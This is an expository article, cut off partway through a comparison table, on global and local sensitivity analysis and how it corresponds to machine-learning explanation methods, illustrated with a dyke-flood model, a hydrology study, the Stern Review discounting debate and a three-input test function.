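# Sensitivity analysis and its correspondence with machine learning interpretation

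## What sensitivity analysis studies, and how a trained model fits

Sensitivity analysis studies how the output of a model depends on its inputs. The model is a function y = f(x1, ..., xd), where x1, ..., xd are the inputs and y is the output. The analyst gives each input a range of values, or a probability distribution over them, and works out how strongly each input affects y. Environmental modellers, engineers and economists do this with simulators, which are models built from theory, such as climate models. Machine learning researchers do nearly the same with models fitted to data, mostly under other names and often with the same mathematics.

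*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses a simplified simulator of a river beside an industrial site as a small teaching example. The simulator has eight inputs, including the highest flow rate of the year, a coefficient for the smoothness of the river bed, the level of the bank and the height of the dyke. Its output is the height by which the water overtops the dyke. Every input has a distribution, and the dyke height, for instance, is equally likely to be anywhere between 7 and 9 metres. The dyke height is a design choice, so its range covers the dykes that someone might build, while the spread in the other seven inputs comes from natural variability, ignorance of the true value or errors of estimation. The calculation is the same for all eight inputs, but an engineer can respond to an influential dyke height by adjusting it, and would take an influential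 flow rate as a warning.

Almost anything an analyst can vary may count as an input. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, list model parameters, the outside data that drive a simulator, boundary and initial conditions, and even the choice between model structures. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, caution that building a model takes many assumptions, that an analyst can vary only some of them, and that the uncertainty in the rest stays unexplored. In the flood example, an analyst who varies all eight inputs still assumes that the river has a wide rectangular cross-section and a constant flow rate, because those simplifications are built into the equation.

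The analyst also chooses which output to study. An input that hardly affects the average water level may matter a lot for the probability of a flood. Razavi and colleagues also allow the output to be an error, such as the difference between a simulator's results and observations.

### Uncertainty analysis, and other uses of the word

Saltelli and colleagues define sensitivity analysis more narrowly, as apportioning the uncertainty in a model's output to the sources of uncertainty in its inputs. They distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which describes how uncertain the output is without tracing that uncertainty to its sources. For the flood model, an uncertainty analysis would produce a distribution of overflow heights. A sensitivity analysis could then show, for example, that the flow rate alone accounts for 30 percent of the variance. Ideally the uncertainty analysis comes first, because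 it measures the uncertainty that the sensitivity analysis apportions.

Many modellers confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that in economics the habit goes back to Edward Leamer's influential 1985 paper, "Sensitivity analysis would help". That paper dealt with whether a regression result holds under different modelling choices, which Saltelli and colleagues would call uncertainty analysis.

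The narrower definition fits trained models a little awkwardly. A bank that scores loan applicants usually has a definite income figure for each of them, and income varies from one applicant to the next. The mathematics still applies because it only needs a distribution. Variance is calculated the same way whether the spread comes from uncertainty about one quantity or from real differences among many cases.

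In medicine and in the evaluation of classifiers, "sensitivity" has an unrelated meaning, which is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Machine learning authors also use "sensitivity analysis" in a narrower sense. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which introduces an explanation method, reserves the term for methods that perturb a model's inputs and record the change in output, and contrasts these with methods that rate an input by how much it helps prediction. The broad definition covers both kinds, because the output studied can be a prediction error as well as a prediction.

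### Local analysis, global analysis and interaction

A local analysis measures how a model's output responds to changes around one point, typically the analyst's best guess for each input. The simplest measure is the partial derivative, the slope of the output as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Its weakness is that the slope at one point may not hold at others. If f = x1², the slope is 0 at x1 = 0 and 6 at x1 = 3. If f = x1x2, the slope with respect to x1 is x2, so it changes whenever x2 does. Only linear models have the same slopes everywhere, so Saltelli and colleagues accept first derivatives as a measure of overall sensitivity only for those models.

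A global analysis covers the whole distribution of the inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that the analyst must generally specify this distribution, which a local analysis does not require. The result then depends on both the function and the distribution, so changing the range of one input can reorder the ranking of all the inputs. There is also less agreement about what a global analysis should compute. For a smooth function, the local measure is the derivative at the chosen point. A global method may average slopes from many points, divide up the output's variance, or compare entire output distributions, and no single definition covers all of these.

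Local analysis is still useful in its own right, because some questions concern a single case, such as an engineer's current design or an applicant's rejected loan.

Much of the trouble with slopes comes from interaction, the part of an output that no sum of single-input effects can reproduce. In the flood model, the overflow is the water level minus the bank level and the dyke height. Bank level and dyke height don't interact, because an extra metre of dyke lowers the overflow by a metre whatever the bank level. Flow rate and bed smoothness interact because the formula divides the flow rate by the smoothness coefficient (and by other terms) and raises the result to the power 0.6. The effect of extra flow therefore depends on the smoothness coefficient. With the other inputs at their central values, doubling the flow from 1,000 to 2,000 cubic metres per second raises the river by about 0.92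 metres when the coefficient is 40, and by about 1.40 metres when it is 20.

Razavi and colleagues distinguish interaction from correlation, which is easy to confuse with it. Correlation is a statistical dependence among the inputs, regardless of the model, while interaction is a property of the function. For example, f = x1 + x2 has no interaction even if its inputs are almost perfectly correlated, while the inputs of f = x1x2 interact even if they are independent.

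### What a trained model is

People write the equations of a simulator, whereas in machine learning a training algorithm selects the function using a table of examples. Each row of the table is one case, such as a past loan. Most columns hold features, the quantities the model receives (income, debt, age), and one column holds the target, the quantity it should predict (whether the borrower repaid). A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty based on the true value. With squared loss, a prediction of 7 when the true value is 10 gets a penalty of 9. Many training algorithms search a family of functions for the one with the lowest average loss on the examples. Developers then check the loss on cases they held back from training, because a function can fit its training examples very well and still do badly on new ones.

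A trained model is a function from features to a prediction, which is all that the definition of sensitivity analysis requires. The sensitivity literature calls features "factors".

People can read some trained models directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with a handful of coefficients. But a single prediction from a neural network may involve millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow. People therefore use post-hoc explanation, which is any method applied after training to describe how the predictions depend on the features. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* (2025) reduces the methods that work for any kind of model to four steps: take a sample of data, alter it, run the model on the altered data, and aggregate the results. For example, one could take a thousand loan applicants, set every income to the same figure, rerun the model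 and average the predictions. This is similar to running the flood simulator a few hundred times with altered inputs.

The words "local" and "global" also appear here, with slightly different meanings. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation describes average behaviour over a data set. These meanings mostly match those in sensitivity analysis, but some local explanations need a distribution, whereas local sensitivity analysis does not. SHAP values, for example, divide one prediction among its features by comparing that case with a whole reference data set.

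A trained function fits sensitivity analysis easily, but its data fit less well. Razavi and colleagues list four differences between computer experiments and typical machine learning data. First, a simulator usually returns the same output for the same inputs, whereas real measurements contain errors. (The trained function is usually just as repeatable; the noise is in its training examples.) Second, a simulator connects inputs to outputs through causes its developers hypothesised, while the associations in a data set need not be causal. Third, machine learning generally relies on very large data sets, which are often impractical to collect from a simulator. Fourth, simulator users choose where in the input space to run it, while machine learning users mostly work with whatever data are available.

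That last difference probably causes the most difficulty. Features in real data tend to depend on one another, which leaves large regions of the feature space with few or no examples. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, note that a model's predictions in such regions do not reflect the process that generated the data. The model still returns predictions there, and a method that alters features freely will use them. A sensitivity result for a trained model primarily describes the model, and Scholbeck and colleagues also stress that a predictive model cannot by itself establish whether a feature causes the real outcome.

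### How the two fields grew apart

Sensitivity analysis has its roots in the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that Ronald Fisher and others developed in the early twentieth century for experiments that were expensive and noisy. In the 1970s researchers began to study the sensitivity of mathematical models systematically, and in 1989 Jerome Sacks and colleagues extended experimental design to computer experiments, where repeating a run adds no information because the output is identical. Local methods came first. Iooss and Lemaître date global methods from the late 1980s, and in 1993 Ilya Sobol' set out the full framework for dividing an output's variance among the inputs. The field has had its own conference since 1995, but it still had no journal of its own when Razavi and colleagues wrote, and its practitioners were scattered across hydrology, nuclear safety, epidemiology and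 many other disciplines.

Interpretation in machine learning also has a long history, since linear regression dates from the early nineteenth century and its coefficients are a kind of explanation. The random forest, a predictor that Leo Breiman built from many decision trees in 2001, came with a measure of feature importance. But according to the *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook, interpretable machine learning only took off as a field around 2015. One motive was the discovery that accurate models could be right for bad reasons, as when a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

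The two groups published in different journals and worked on different problems, so they sometimes did the same work twice. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding showed how to decompose a function into terms that involve one input, two inputs and so on, and this became the basis of variance-based sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers redeveloped the approach in 2001 as partial dependence, the average prediction as a function of one feature. Art Owen introduced Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, to sensitivity analysis in 2014, and they became popular in machine learning after a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. Razavi and colleagues describe the two fields' uses of Shapley values as independent developments.

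The two fields were never completely separate. By the mid-1990s some researchers were already changing the inputs of neural networks one at a time, or computing the networks' derivatives, and calling it sensitivity analysis. Simulator users also train models. When one run takes hours, they fit a fast surrogate model to a limited number of runs and analyse the surrogate. (In explainable machine learning, "surrogate" often means instead a simple, readable model that stands in for a complicated one.) Yet Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, find surrogate modelling and explainable AI to be largely disjoint fields. The difference in scale probably contributes. Their keyword search for "machine learning" with "interpretable" found 8,097 publications for 2025 alone.

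Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, urged machine learning researchers to look at sensitivity analysis. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining vision models, calls global sensitivity analysis a mature field whose tools explainable AI needs to adapt. Scholbeck and colleagues go further and argue that interpreting a trained model is a form of sensitivity analysis.

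### A running example

A function of three inputs is enough to bring out the differences between methods, and it serves as the common test case below:

f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

The three inputs are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the function is a simulator with three uncertain parameters or a trained model with three standardised features.

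All five terms have variance 1. The single inputs have it by construction. The term x1x2 has mean 0, so its variance is the average of x1²x2². Because the inputs are independent, this equals the average of x1² times the average of x2², or 1 × 1 = 1. The same reasoning covers x1x2x3. The terms are also uncorrelated, because the product of any two of them contains at least one input exactly once, and since that input averages zero, so does the product. The variances therefore add, and the output has mean 0 and variance 5.

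So far this is uncertainty analysis, and the result already depends on the input distribution as well as on the formula. If x1 had a standard deviation of 2, the three terms that contain it would each have variance 4, and the total variance would be 14 with no change to f.

Swapping x1 and x2 leaves f unchanged, so any global method that treats the inputs alike must rank those two as equally important. How x3 compares with them is an open question. Counting the terms that contain each input, two for x3 and three for each of the others, doesn't settle it, because the product terms involve several inputs. Setting any one input to zero makes x1x2x3 zero. One could credit each of the three with all of that term's variance, with a share of it, or with none, since no input produces it alone.

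One rule may suit the purpose of the analysis better than another. Deciding which input to measure more precisely is a different problem from deciding which input can safely stay fixed. Razavi and colleagues contrast sensitivity analysis with optimisation, where the best solution to a problem is the same whichever algorithm finds it. Sensitivity analysis has no such common standard, so reasonable methods will rank the inputs of this function differently without any of them being wrong.

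## Sensitivity analysis in environmental modelling, engineering and economics

The most useful ranking of inputs depends on its purpose, which varies considerably between fields. Hydrologists often want to know which of several dozen parameters they can ignore. Economists are more likely to ask whether a policy conclusion would hold under a different assumption.

### River flow in British Columbia

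Hydrologists simulate a river by tracking water as it moves between stores such as snow, topsoil and groundwater. Many parameters in these simulators, such as the fastest rate at which topsoil can release water, describe a whole catchment, and no instrument measures them. Hydrologists therefore calibrate the simulator by adjusting its parameters until the simulated flow resembles the measured flow. Each extra parameter makes calibration harder, so it helps to know in advance which ones have little effect on the simulated flow.

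*Simultaneously determining global sensitivities of model parameters and model structure* (Mai, Craig and Tolson, 2020) analyses the sensitivity of a simulator of the Salmon River, which drains 4,230 square kilometres of mostly evergreen forest in the Canadian Rockies. The simulator turns daily temperature and precipitation into daily streamflow, and the analysis covers 1991 to 2010. The simulator has 35 uncertain parameters. Its equations are also uncertain, because hydrologists have competing formulas for processes such as infiltration (water soaking into soil) and evaporation. The formulas selected for the study can combine into 108 different simulators.

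They blended the 108 simulators into one. At each time step, the software computed each process with every candidate formula and took a weighted average of the results. Eight random numbers set the weights and were also treated as inputs, bringing the total to 43. For each input they estimated the total index, which is the share of the output's variance that would remain if one knew every other input. This took 45,000 runs, whereas analysing the 108 simulators separately would have taken about 3.26 million.

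The four parameters that control how much energy reaches the snowpack ranked highest. Thirteen of the 35 parameters accounted for 96.5 percent of the variability when the weights were excluded and 77.2 percent when they were included. Mai and colleagues also grouped the parameters by process. The three processes that adjust the incoming rain, snow and melt energy accounted for 42.1 percent, surface processes for 38.5 percent and soil processes for 19.2 percent. These figures add up to 99.8 percent, whereas total indices usually add up to more than 100 because they include each interaction once for every input involved. The percentages are therefore probably shares of the summed indices rather than strict shares of variance.

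The practical advice was to fix the other 22 parameters at default values before calibrating. How safe that is depends partly on how the sensitivity indices are averaged over days. Mai and colleagues weighted each day's indices by the variance of that day's flow. Suppose a parameter explains 80 percent of the variance on a dry day when the variance is 1, and 10 percent on a flood day when it is 99. Its weighted average over the two days is 10.7 percent. Someone forecasting summer droughts might therefore need to calibrate parameters that look negligible in such a ranking.

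They also found the three infiltration formulas equally influential, and took this as a sign that the choice between them would not affect the simulator's performance. This inference seems less secure, because equal influence means that the formulas spread the simulated flow equally widely. They can still spread it around different values, and one may fit the measurements better.

The output in this study was the flow. Many hydrologists instead use the error between simulated and measured flow. Gupta and Razavi (2018), in *Revisiting the Basis of Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamical Earth System Models*, consider this a serious conceptual mistake if the aim is to learn how the simulator responds to its parameters. For example, if changing a parameter moves the simulated flow from 10 units below the measurement to 10 units above it, the squared error stays the same even though the flow has changed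 by 20 units. Gupta and Razavi argue that analysing the error tests identifiability, meaning whether the data can determine a parameter's value. They compared the two approaches on HBV-SASK, a river-flow simulator with 10 parameters, for the Oldman basin in Canada. The approaches gave different results for which parameters most strongly controlled the simulator.

Mai and colleagues drew a conclusion about calibration from a sensitivity analysis of simulated flow, an inference that works in only one direction. If a parameter barely changes the simulated flow, it also barely changes the error in that flow, so flow measurements can't determine the parameter's value. However, an influential parameter may also be impossible to calibrate, for instance when a second parameter can cancel its effect.

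### The cost of a dyke

The flood example of Iooss and Lemaître is small enough to check by hand. The overflow S, in metres, is

S = Zv + H − Hd − Cb, with H = (Q / (B · Ks · √((Zm − Zv) / L)))^0.6

H is the depth of the river, Q its flow rate, Ks the smoothness coefficient of its bed, B its width and L the length of the stretch. Zm and Zv are the levels at the upstream and downstream ends, Hd is the height of the dyke and Cb is the level of the bank. With a flow of 1,013 cubic metres per second and the other inputs at their central values, H is 2.14 metres and S is −11.36 metres, so the water is more than 11 metres below the top of the dyke.

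Iooss and Lemaître add a second output, the cost in millions of euros. A flood (S above 0) costs 1. If there is no flood, maintenance costs 0.2 + 0.8(1 − exp(−1000/S⁴)), which rises from about 0.2 towards 1 as the water approaches the top of the dyke. Construction costs 0.4 for a dyke up to 8 metres high and Hd/20 for a higher one.

With the specified input ranges, the flood never happens, because even the worst combination (highest flow, roughest bed, lowest dyke and so on) gives S = −3.66. All the variation in cost therefore comes from maintenance and construction. The example is still good for teaching, but its cost indices don't describe what drives flood damage.

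After a screening of 45 runs, Iooss and Lemaître fixed the river's width, length and upstream level, and let five inputs vary. In a linear regression on 100 runs, dyke height accounted for 26 percent of the variance of S, nearly as much as the flow rate, which accounted for 28 percent. By the same method, dyke height accounted for 0 percent of the variance of the cost.

That zero is an artefact of fitting straight lines. With the central values above, the annual cost is about 667,000 euros for a 7-metre dyke, 647,000 for an 8-metre dyke and 684,000 for a 9-metre dyke. Up to 8 metres, a higher dyke cuts maintenance and adds nothing to construction, while beyond 8 metres the construction cost rises faster than maintenance falls. A straight line through those three points is nearly flat. The effect of dyke height also depends on the river's flow and smoothness. With a flow of 2,500 and a smoothness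 coefficient of 20, going from 7 to 8 metres saves about 66,000 euros instead of 20,000.

Variance-based indices do not assume that a model is linear. In a cost model, Iooss and Lemaître found that dyke height had a first-order index of 12.5 percent, which is the share of output variance it explains alone, and a total index of 18.1 percent. For flow rate, the indices were 35.5 and 48.2 percent. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) lists similar values for dyke height in the same model, at 11.9 and 17.7 percent.

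An engineer choosing a dyke height needs the curve of cost against height as well as these indices. An index of 18.1 percent means that the choice matters, but the advice to stop near 8 metres in an ordinary year comes from the curve.

### Climate costs and business cycles

Sensitivity analysis played a more public role in the debate over the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. As Mityakov and Rühl (2009) describe it, the Review reduced the problem to two numbers, the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of climate change, and concluded that acting early would cost less. Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the conclusion depends on how much a future loss counts today.

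Economists usually set the discount rate at δ + ηg. The pure rate of time preference, δ, discounts future welfare merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. Stern used 0.1 percent a year for δ and 1 for η, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent when growth is about 1.3 percent. A loss of 1 million euros a century from now then counts as about 247,000 euros today. William Nordhaus, a leading critic, used 1.5 percent for δ and 2 for η in his own model. With growth still at 1.3 percent, replacing only Stern's δ with Nordhaus's lowers the figure to 61,000 euros, replacing only η lowers it to 67,000, and replacing both lowers it to 17,000.

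Many critics attacked the Review for setting the pure rate of time preference so close to zero. Mityakov and Rühl tested how much the Review's conclusions depended on that choice, and argued that a rate near zero discriminates against people alive now. Defenders of the low rate reply that a person's welfare should not count for less because of when they were born.

Stern's team answered its critics with further sensitivity analyses, and the critics produced their own. Both sides changed one assumption at a time. In the example above, the two separate changes reduce the value by 186,000 and 179,000 euros. These reductions add up to more than the original 247,000 euros, so their sum cannot be the joint effect. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres reviewed the exchange in 2010 and concluded that, because assumptions were changed one at a time, sensitivity analysis had not helped either side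 support its conclusions.

A global analysis would have shown how the assumptions act together, but it could not have settled the dispute, because it needs a distribution for each input and the pure rate of time preference is largely an ethical choice. A uniform distribution between 0 and 2 percent would average over moral positions that no single person holds all at once. It seems more honest to report a separate result for each rate, so that readers can find the one for the rate they accept.

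*What has Global Sensitivity Analysis ever done for us?* (Wagener and Pianosi, 2019), a review of applications in the earth sciences, cites a 2016 survey of papers that use the term "sensitivity analysis". The largest fraction of those papers took a local approach.

*Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models* (Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues, 2019) proposed two outputs for a global sensitivity analysis. Variance-based indices rank the parameters by importance, and "univariate effects" show the direction in which each parameter moves the result. A univariate effect is the average output as a function of one parameter. When the parameters are independent, it is the same as the partial dependence curve used in machine learning.

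Harenberg and colleagues applied the method to a standard real-business-cycle model, in which households decide how much to work, consume and invest while productivity fluctuates at random, and compared it with local analysis. Varying one parameter around a single calibrated point does not show how its effect depends on the other parameters. This dependence appears even in the simplest prediction of such a model, the long-run ratio of capital to quarterly output. The ratio is α / (1/β − 1 + d), where α is capital's share of income, β is the weight that households give to the next quarter, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. With α at 0.33 and d at 2.5 percent a quarter, raising β from 0.98 to 0.995 takes the ratio from 7.3 to 11.0. With d at 1.5 percent, the same change takes it from 9.3 to 16.5, nearly double the effect.

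### Prioritising, fixing and mapping

Practitioners call the purpose of an analysis its setting. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, the setting determines what "important" means and so justifies the choice of method. Three settings have standard names, and the cases above include all three.

Factor prioritisation means finding the input whose true value, once known, would reduce the output's variance most on average. The first-order index measures this average reduction. For the cost of the dyke, learning the flow rate would remove 35.5 percent of the variance on average. But nobody can learn next year's highest flow in advance, and the dyke height is the engineer's decision. An engineer with money for one survey might do better to measure the smoothness of the river bed, which has a first-order index of 15.9 percent. The index does not account for whether an input can be measured or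 how much that would cost, so the analyst has to consider both separately.

Factor fixing identifies inputs that the analyst can set to any value in their range without much effect on the output. Mai and colleagues did this with 22 parameters. The first-order index is the wrong measure here, because an input with no effect alone may have a large effect in combination with others. If f = x1x2 and both inputs average zero, each has a first-order index of 0, yet setting x1 to zero makes the output zero. Fixing therefore requires a total index near zero, and the analyst must decide how near. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives 5 percent of the variance as an example threshold, under which the bank level in the flood model counts as non-influential. If dozens of inputs fall just under such a threshold, fixing all of them could remove a noticeable part of the variance, so the group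 is worth checking as a whole.

In factor mapping, the analyst starts from a set of outputs, such as all the dangerous ones, and works back to the inputs that produce them. One technique, Monte Carlo filtering, involves running the model many times with random inputs, separating the runs that land in the region of interest from the rest, and comparing the inputs of the two groups. Iooss and Lemaître did something similar visually. They drew 10,000 runs of the flood model as lines across a chart with one axis per input, and highlighted the 5 percent with the highest overflow. Those lines clustered at high flow rates and low smoothness coefficients. A sensitivity index could not have revealed this combination because it averages over all runs.

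The Stern dispute fits none of the three very well, since the question was whether a recommendation would change. Wagener and Pianosi treat this as a separate use, testing how robust a decision is to the modelling assumptions. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025), a practical comparison of methods, also lists robust decision-making as a purpose, along with diagnosing a model's behaviour. Its division into local and global methods comes from the 2021 paper by Razavi and colleagues, so the basic vocabulary seems fairly stable, although the list of purposes is not settled.

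### Surrogate models

Global methods need many model runs. Iooss and Lemaître used 700,000 runs for a single estimate of the five pairs of indices in the flood example, and they repeated the estimate 100 times to see how much it varied. This is easy when the model is a one-line formula, but if each run took an hour, one estimate would take 80 years.

The usual remedy is a surrogate model. The analyst typically runs the simulator a modest number of times, at points spread evenly over the input space, and trains the surrogate on these runs, with the inputs as features and the simulator's output as the target. The analyst then checks the surrogate's predictions against further runs that were not used for training.

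Some surrogates make the sampling unnecessary. Harenberg and colleagues fitted a polynomial whose terms are uncorrelated under the chosen input distribution, so the indices follow directly from the coefficients. The running example, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, already has this form, and its five terms contribute a variance of 1 each. If the coefficient of x3 were 3 instead of 1, that term would contribute 3², or 9, out of a total variance of 13.

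A surrogate is a trained model, so explaining one is both sensitivity analysis and machine learning interpretation. In their April 2026 survey, Palar and colleagues recommend working from global to local explanations. An engineer would first rank the inputs over the whole design space and check that the trends make physical sense. The engineer can then use local explanations to examine individual designs, such as an optimum or a critical failure. The findings guide further simulation, such as new runs where the surrogate looks doubtful.

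Palar and colleagues also warn that a surrogate adds its own uncertainty and assumptions. The simulator already differs from the real river, and the surrogate differs from the simulator. This extra error can be measured directly in the flood example, because Iooss and Lemaître calculated the indices for the cost with both the simulator and the surrogate. Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method, trained on 100 simulator runs.

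| Input | First-order, simulator | First-order, surrogate | Total, simulator | Total, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 35.5% | 38.9% | 48.2% | 45.5% |
| Smoothness of bed | 15.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% | 21.0% |
| Downstream level | 18.3% | 18.8% | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| Dyke height | 12.5% | 13.9% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Bank level | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

The surrogate's agreement with the simulator is impressive for 100 runs. The surrogate ranks the inputs by first-order index exactly as the simulator does. The simulator puts bed smoothness ahead of the downstream level by total index, while the surrogate puts it slightly behind. Iooss and Lemaître describe the errors as below 15 percent, although the total index for smoothness is off by 17 percent.

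The errors also have a pattern, with the surrogate understating interactions. The simulator's first-order indices add up to 86.0 percent, which leaves 14.0 percent of the variance to interactions, while the surrogate's add up to 92.1 percent and leave only 7.9 percent. The surrogate lost nearly half of the interaction variance even though its estimated predictivity was 99 percent, meaning that it left only 1 percent of the total variance unexplained.

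Both figures can be right. Suppose a surrogate reproduces everything perfectly except the interactions, which it shrinks by a quarter. Its error is then a quarter of the interaction part, with a variance of 0.25² × 14.0, or about 0.9 percent of the total. But the interaction variance in the surrogate is 0.75² × 14.0, or about 7.9 percent of the simulator's variance, instead of 14.0 percent. So a small prediction error can accompany a much larger error in an index. Iooss and Lemaître take the unexplained 1 percent as the part missing from the sensitivity analysis. That is correct for the variance, but it does not limit the error in an individual index as tightly.

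Errors of this size rarely matter for prioritisation, but they matter more for factor fixing, because a smooth surrogate may underestimate the importance of an input that acts mainly through interactions. An engineer can guard against this by running the original simulator a few more times with the supposedly unimportant inputs at their extremes.

### Sensitivity auditing and official guidance

All of these methods take the model as given. Sensitivity auditing also examines how people built the model and what they use it for. Its proponents designed it for policy disputes, in which the parties may disagree about the evidence and also have an interest in how uncertain it appears. It is a seven-point checklist that ends with a thorough sensitivity analysis. The other points include checking whether the mathematics is more complicated than the job requires, whether the model has hidden assumptions,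 whether someone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty to suit a purpose, and whether the model addresses the right problem.

An auditor of the dyke study would ask why an analysis of flood costs includes no floods, a defect that none of the indices in the table reveals. In the Stern case, an auditor would have asked for a prominent statement of the Review's ethical assumption and, before publication, a demonstration of how the conclusion changed with it. Neither step requires advanced statistics. The approach's weakness is that it has no fixed standard for passing an analysis. Competent auditors can disagree about whether a framing is fair, and a hostile auditor can always find another assumption to object to.

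The European Commission describes sensitivity auditing in its guidelines for impact assessments, the studies that accompany its policy proposals. It considers auditing more suitable than sensitivity analysis alone when stakeholders strongly disagree about the nature of the problem, but still advises a sensitivity analysis as one step of the audit. In conference slides, Saltelli (2016) also quotes a warning against "quantification at all costs", because some processes are too complex, or the data too scarce, for a meaningful numerical prediction.

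Scholbeck and colleagues write that the European Union requires sensitivity analysis for policy assessment. The wording on auditing is softer, with terms such as "advisable" and "more suitable", and leaves much to the judgement of the officials who prepare an assessment. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency recommended in 2009 that model developers and users carry out sensitivity and uncertainty analysis to help determine when a model is fit to inform a decision.

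## Changing one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst picks a reference point, changes one input while holding the others fixed, records the change in output, and goes back to the reference point before changing the next input. Both sides of the Stern dispute worked this way. A common version moves each input to its maximum and then to its minimum, and Saltelli and colleagues write the resulting measure for input i as

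(y_max − y_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here y_max is the output when input i is at its maximum, x_max, and y_min is the output when input i is at its minimum, x_min, with every other input at its reference value. With d inputs, this takes 2d runs, plus one for the reference point.

As the step shrinks, the ratio approaches the partial derivative at the reference point. In their battery simulation study, *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues therefore treat the one-at-a-time method as a coarse approximation to the gradient, which is the list of all the partial derivatives at a point.

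The two can differ a lot when the function bends. In the flood example, the annual cost falls until the dyke reaches 8 metres and then rises, so the measure above gives only 8,500 euros per metre between 7 and 9 metres. The derivative doesn't exist at 8 metres, because the slope is about −16,000 euros per metre just below that height and +34,000 just above.

Analysts often present these results in a tornado diagram, where each input has a bar connecting the outputs at that input's low and high values. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, note that two points per input cannot reveal a nonlinear response. A spider diagram uses more points and draws a line for each input, but it changes every input by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic.

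For the running example, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the partial derivatives are 1 + x2 + x2x3 for x1, 1 + x1 + x1x3 for x2, and 1 + x1x2 for x3. At the origin, where every input is at its mean, all three equal 1. Changing one input by a larger amount gives no more information, because both product terms stay at zero while the other two inputs are zero. The analyst gets the same results as for x1 + x2 + x3 and misses the two interactions, which contribute 2 of the 5 units of variance. At the point (1, 1, 1), the derivatives are 3, 3 and 2.

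### Counterparts in machine learning

Gradient saliency uses the same partial derivatives, calculated for a trained model at one case. For an image classifier, the result is usually a map that colours each pixel by the size of its derivative. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. Simulator developers use an equivalent called the adjoint method, which Saltelli and colleagues still class as one-at-a-time.

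The main difference is that analysts usually differentiate a simulator at one reference point, their best guess, whereas each case has its own saliency map. Raw derivatives also can't rank features with different units. This isn't a problem for pixels, which share a scale, but a loan model's derivative with respect to income is a thousand times larger if income is in thousands of euros instead of euros.

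A derivative can also be tiny for a feature that strongly affects the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−10x)). At x = 1 the prediction is 0.99995 and the derivative is about 0.0005, because the curve is nearly flat there. Yet setting x to 0 would lower the prediction to 0.5.

Occlusion and feature ablation make a finite change of this kind. Occlusion covers part of an image, for instance with a grey patch, and feature ablation sets a feature to a baseline value such as zero or the average. The change in prediction measures the importance of whatever was removed. ("Ablation" can also mean removing internal components of a network.) Both methods work for decision trees, where derivatives are useless because predictions change in steps, which makes the derivatives zero almost everywhere.

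In the running example, f equals 5 at (1, 1, 1). Setting x1 or x2 to zero lowers it to 2, and setting x3 to zero lowers it to 3, so the drops are 3, 3 and 2. They match the derivatives because f is linear in each input when the others are held fixed. The drops add up to 8, more than the 5 units to be explained, because x1x2 counts towards two of the drops and x1x2x3 towards all three.

Removal can also give totals that are too low. If a model predicts the larger of x1 and x2, and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the prediction at 1. Both features then appear irrelevant, although removing them together would lower the prediction to 0.

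A simulator study usually starts from an ordinary point and moves one input away from it, while occlusion starts from the case of interest and moves one feature towards an ordinary value. In the running example, raising each input from 0 to 1 at the origin changes the output by 1, 1 and 1, but lowering each from 1 to 0 at (1, 1, 1) changes it by 3, 3 and 2.

An individual conditional expectation curve, which Alex Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows how a model's prediction for one case changes as one feature varies over its range and the others stay fixed. A line in a spider diagram is the same calculation if the reference point is a real case, but machine learning practitioners typically draw the curves of many cases on one chart. For x1 in the running example, the case (1, 1, 1) has the curve 2 + 3x1, while any case with x2 = −1 and x3 = 1 has the curve −x1. One curve rises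 and the other falls, so x1 must interact with at least one other feature, which neither curve would show alone. Averaging the curves over all cases gives the partial dependence, which is x1.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline b to the case x. The amount it assigns to feature i is

(xi − bi) × the average of ∂f/∂xi along the line

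On the straight line from the origin to (1, 1, 1), all three inputs equal t at a fraction t of the way along. The derivative for x1 is 1 + t + t², which averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The result for x2 is the same, and for x3 it is 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. These add up to 5. For smooth functions, the total always equals the difference between the predictions for the case and the baseline. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one input, but all the inputs change together along the line, so the method picks up interactions. The usual one-at-a-time designs for simulators have no direct equivalent.

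| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at the origin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
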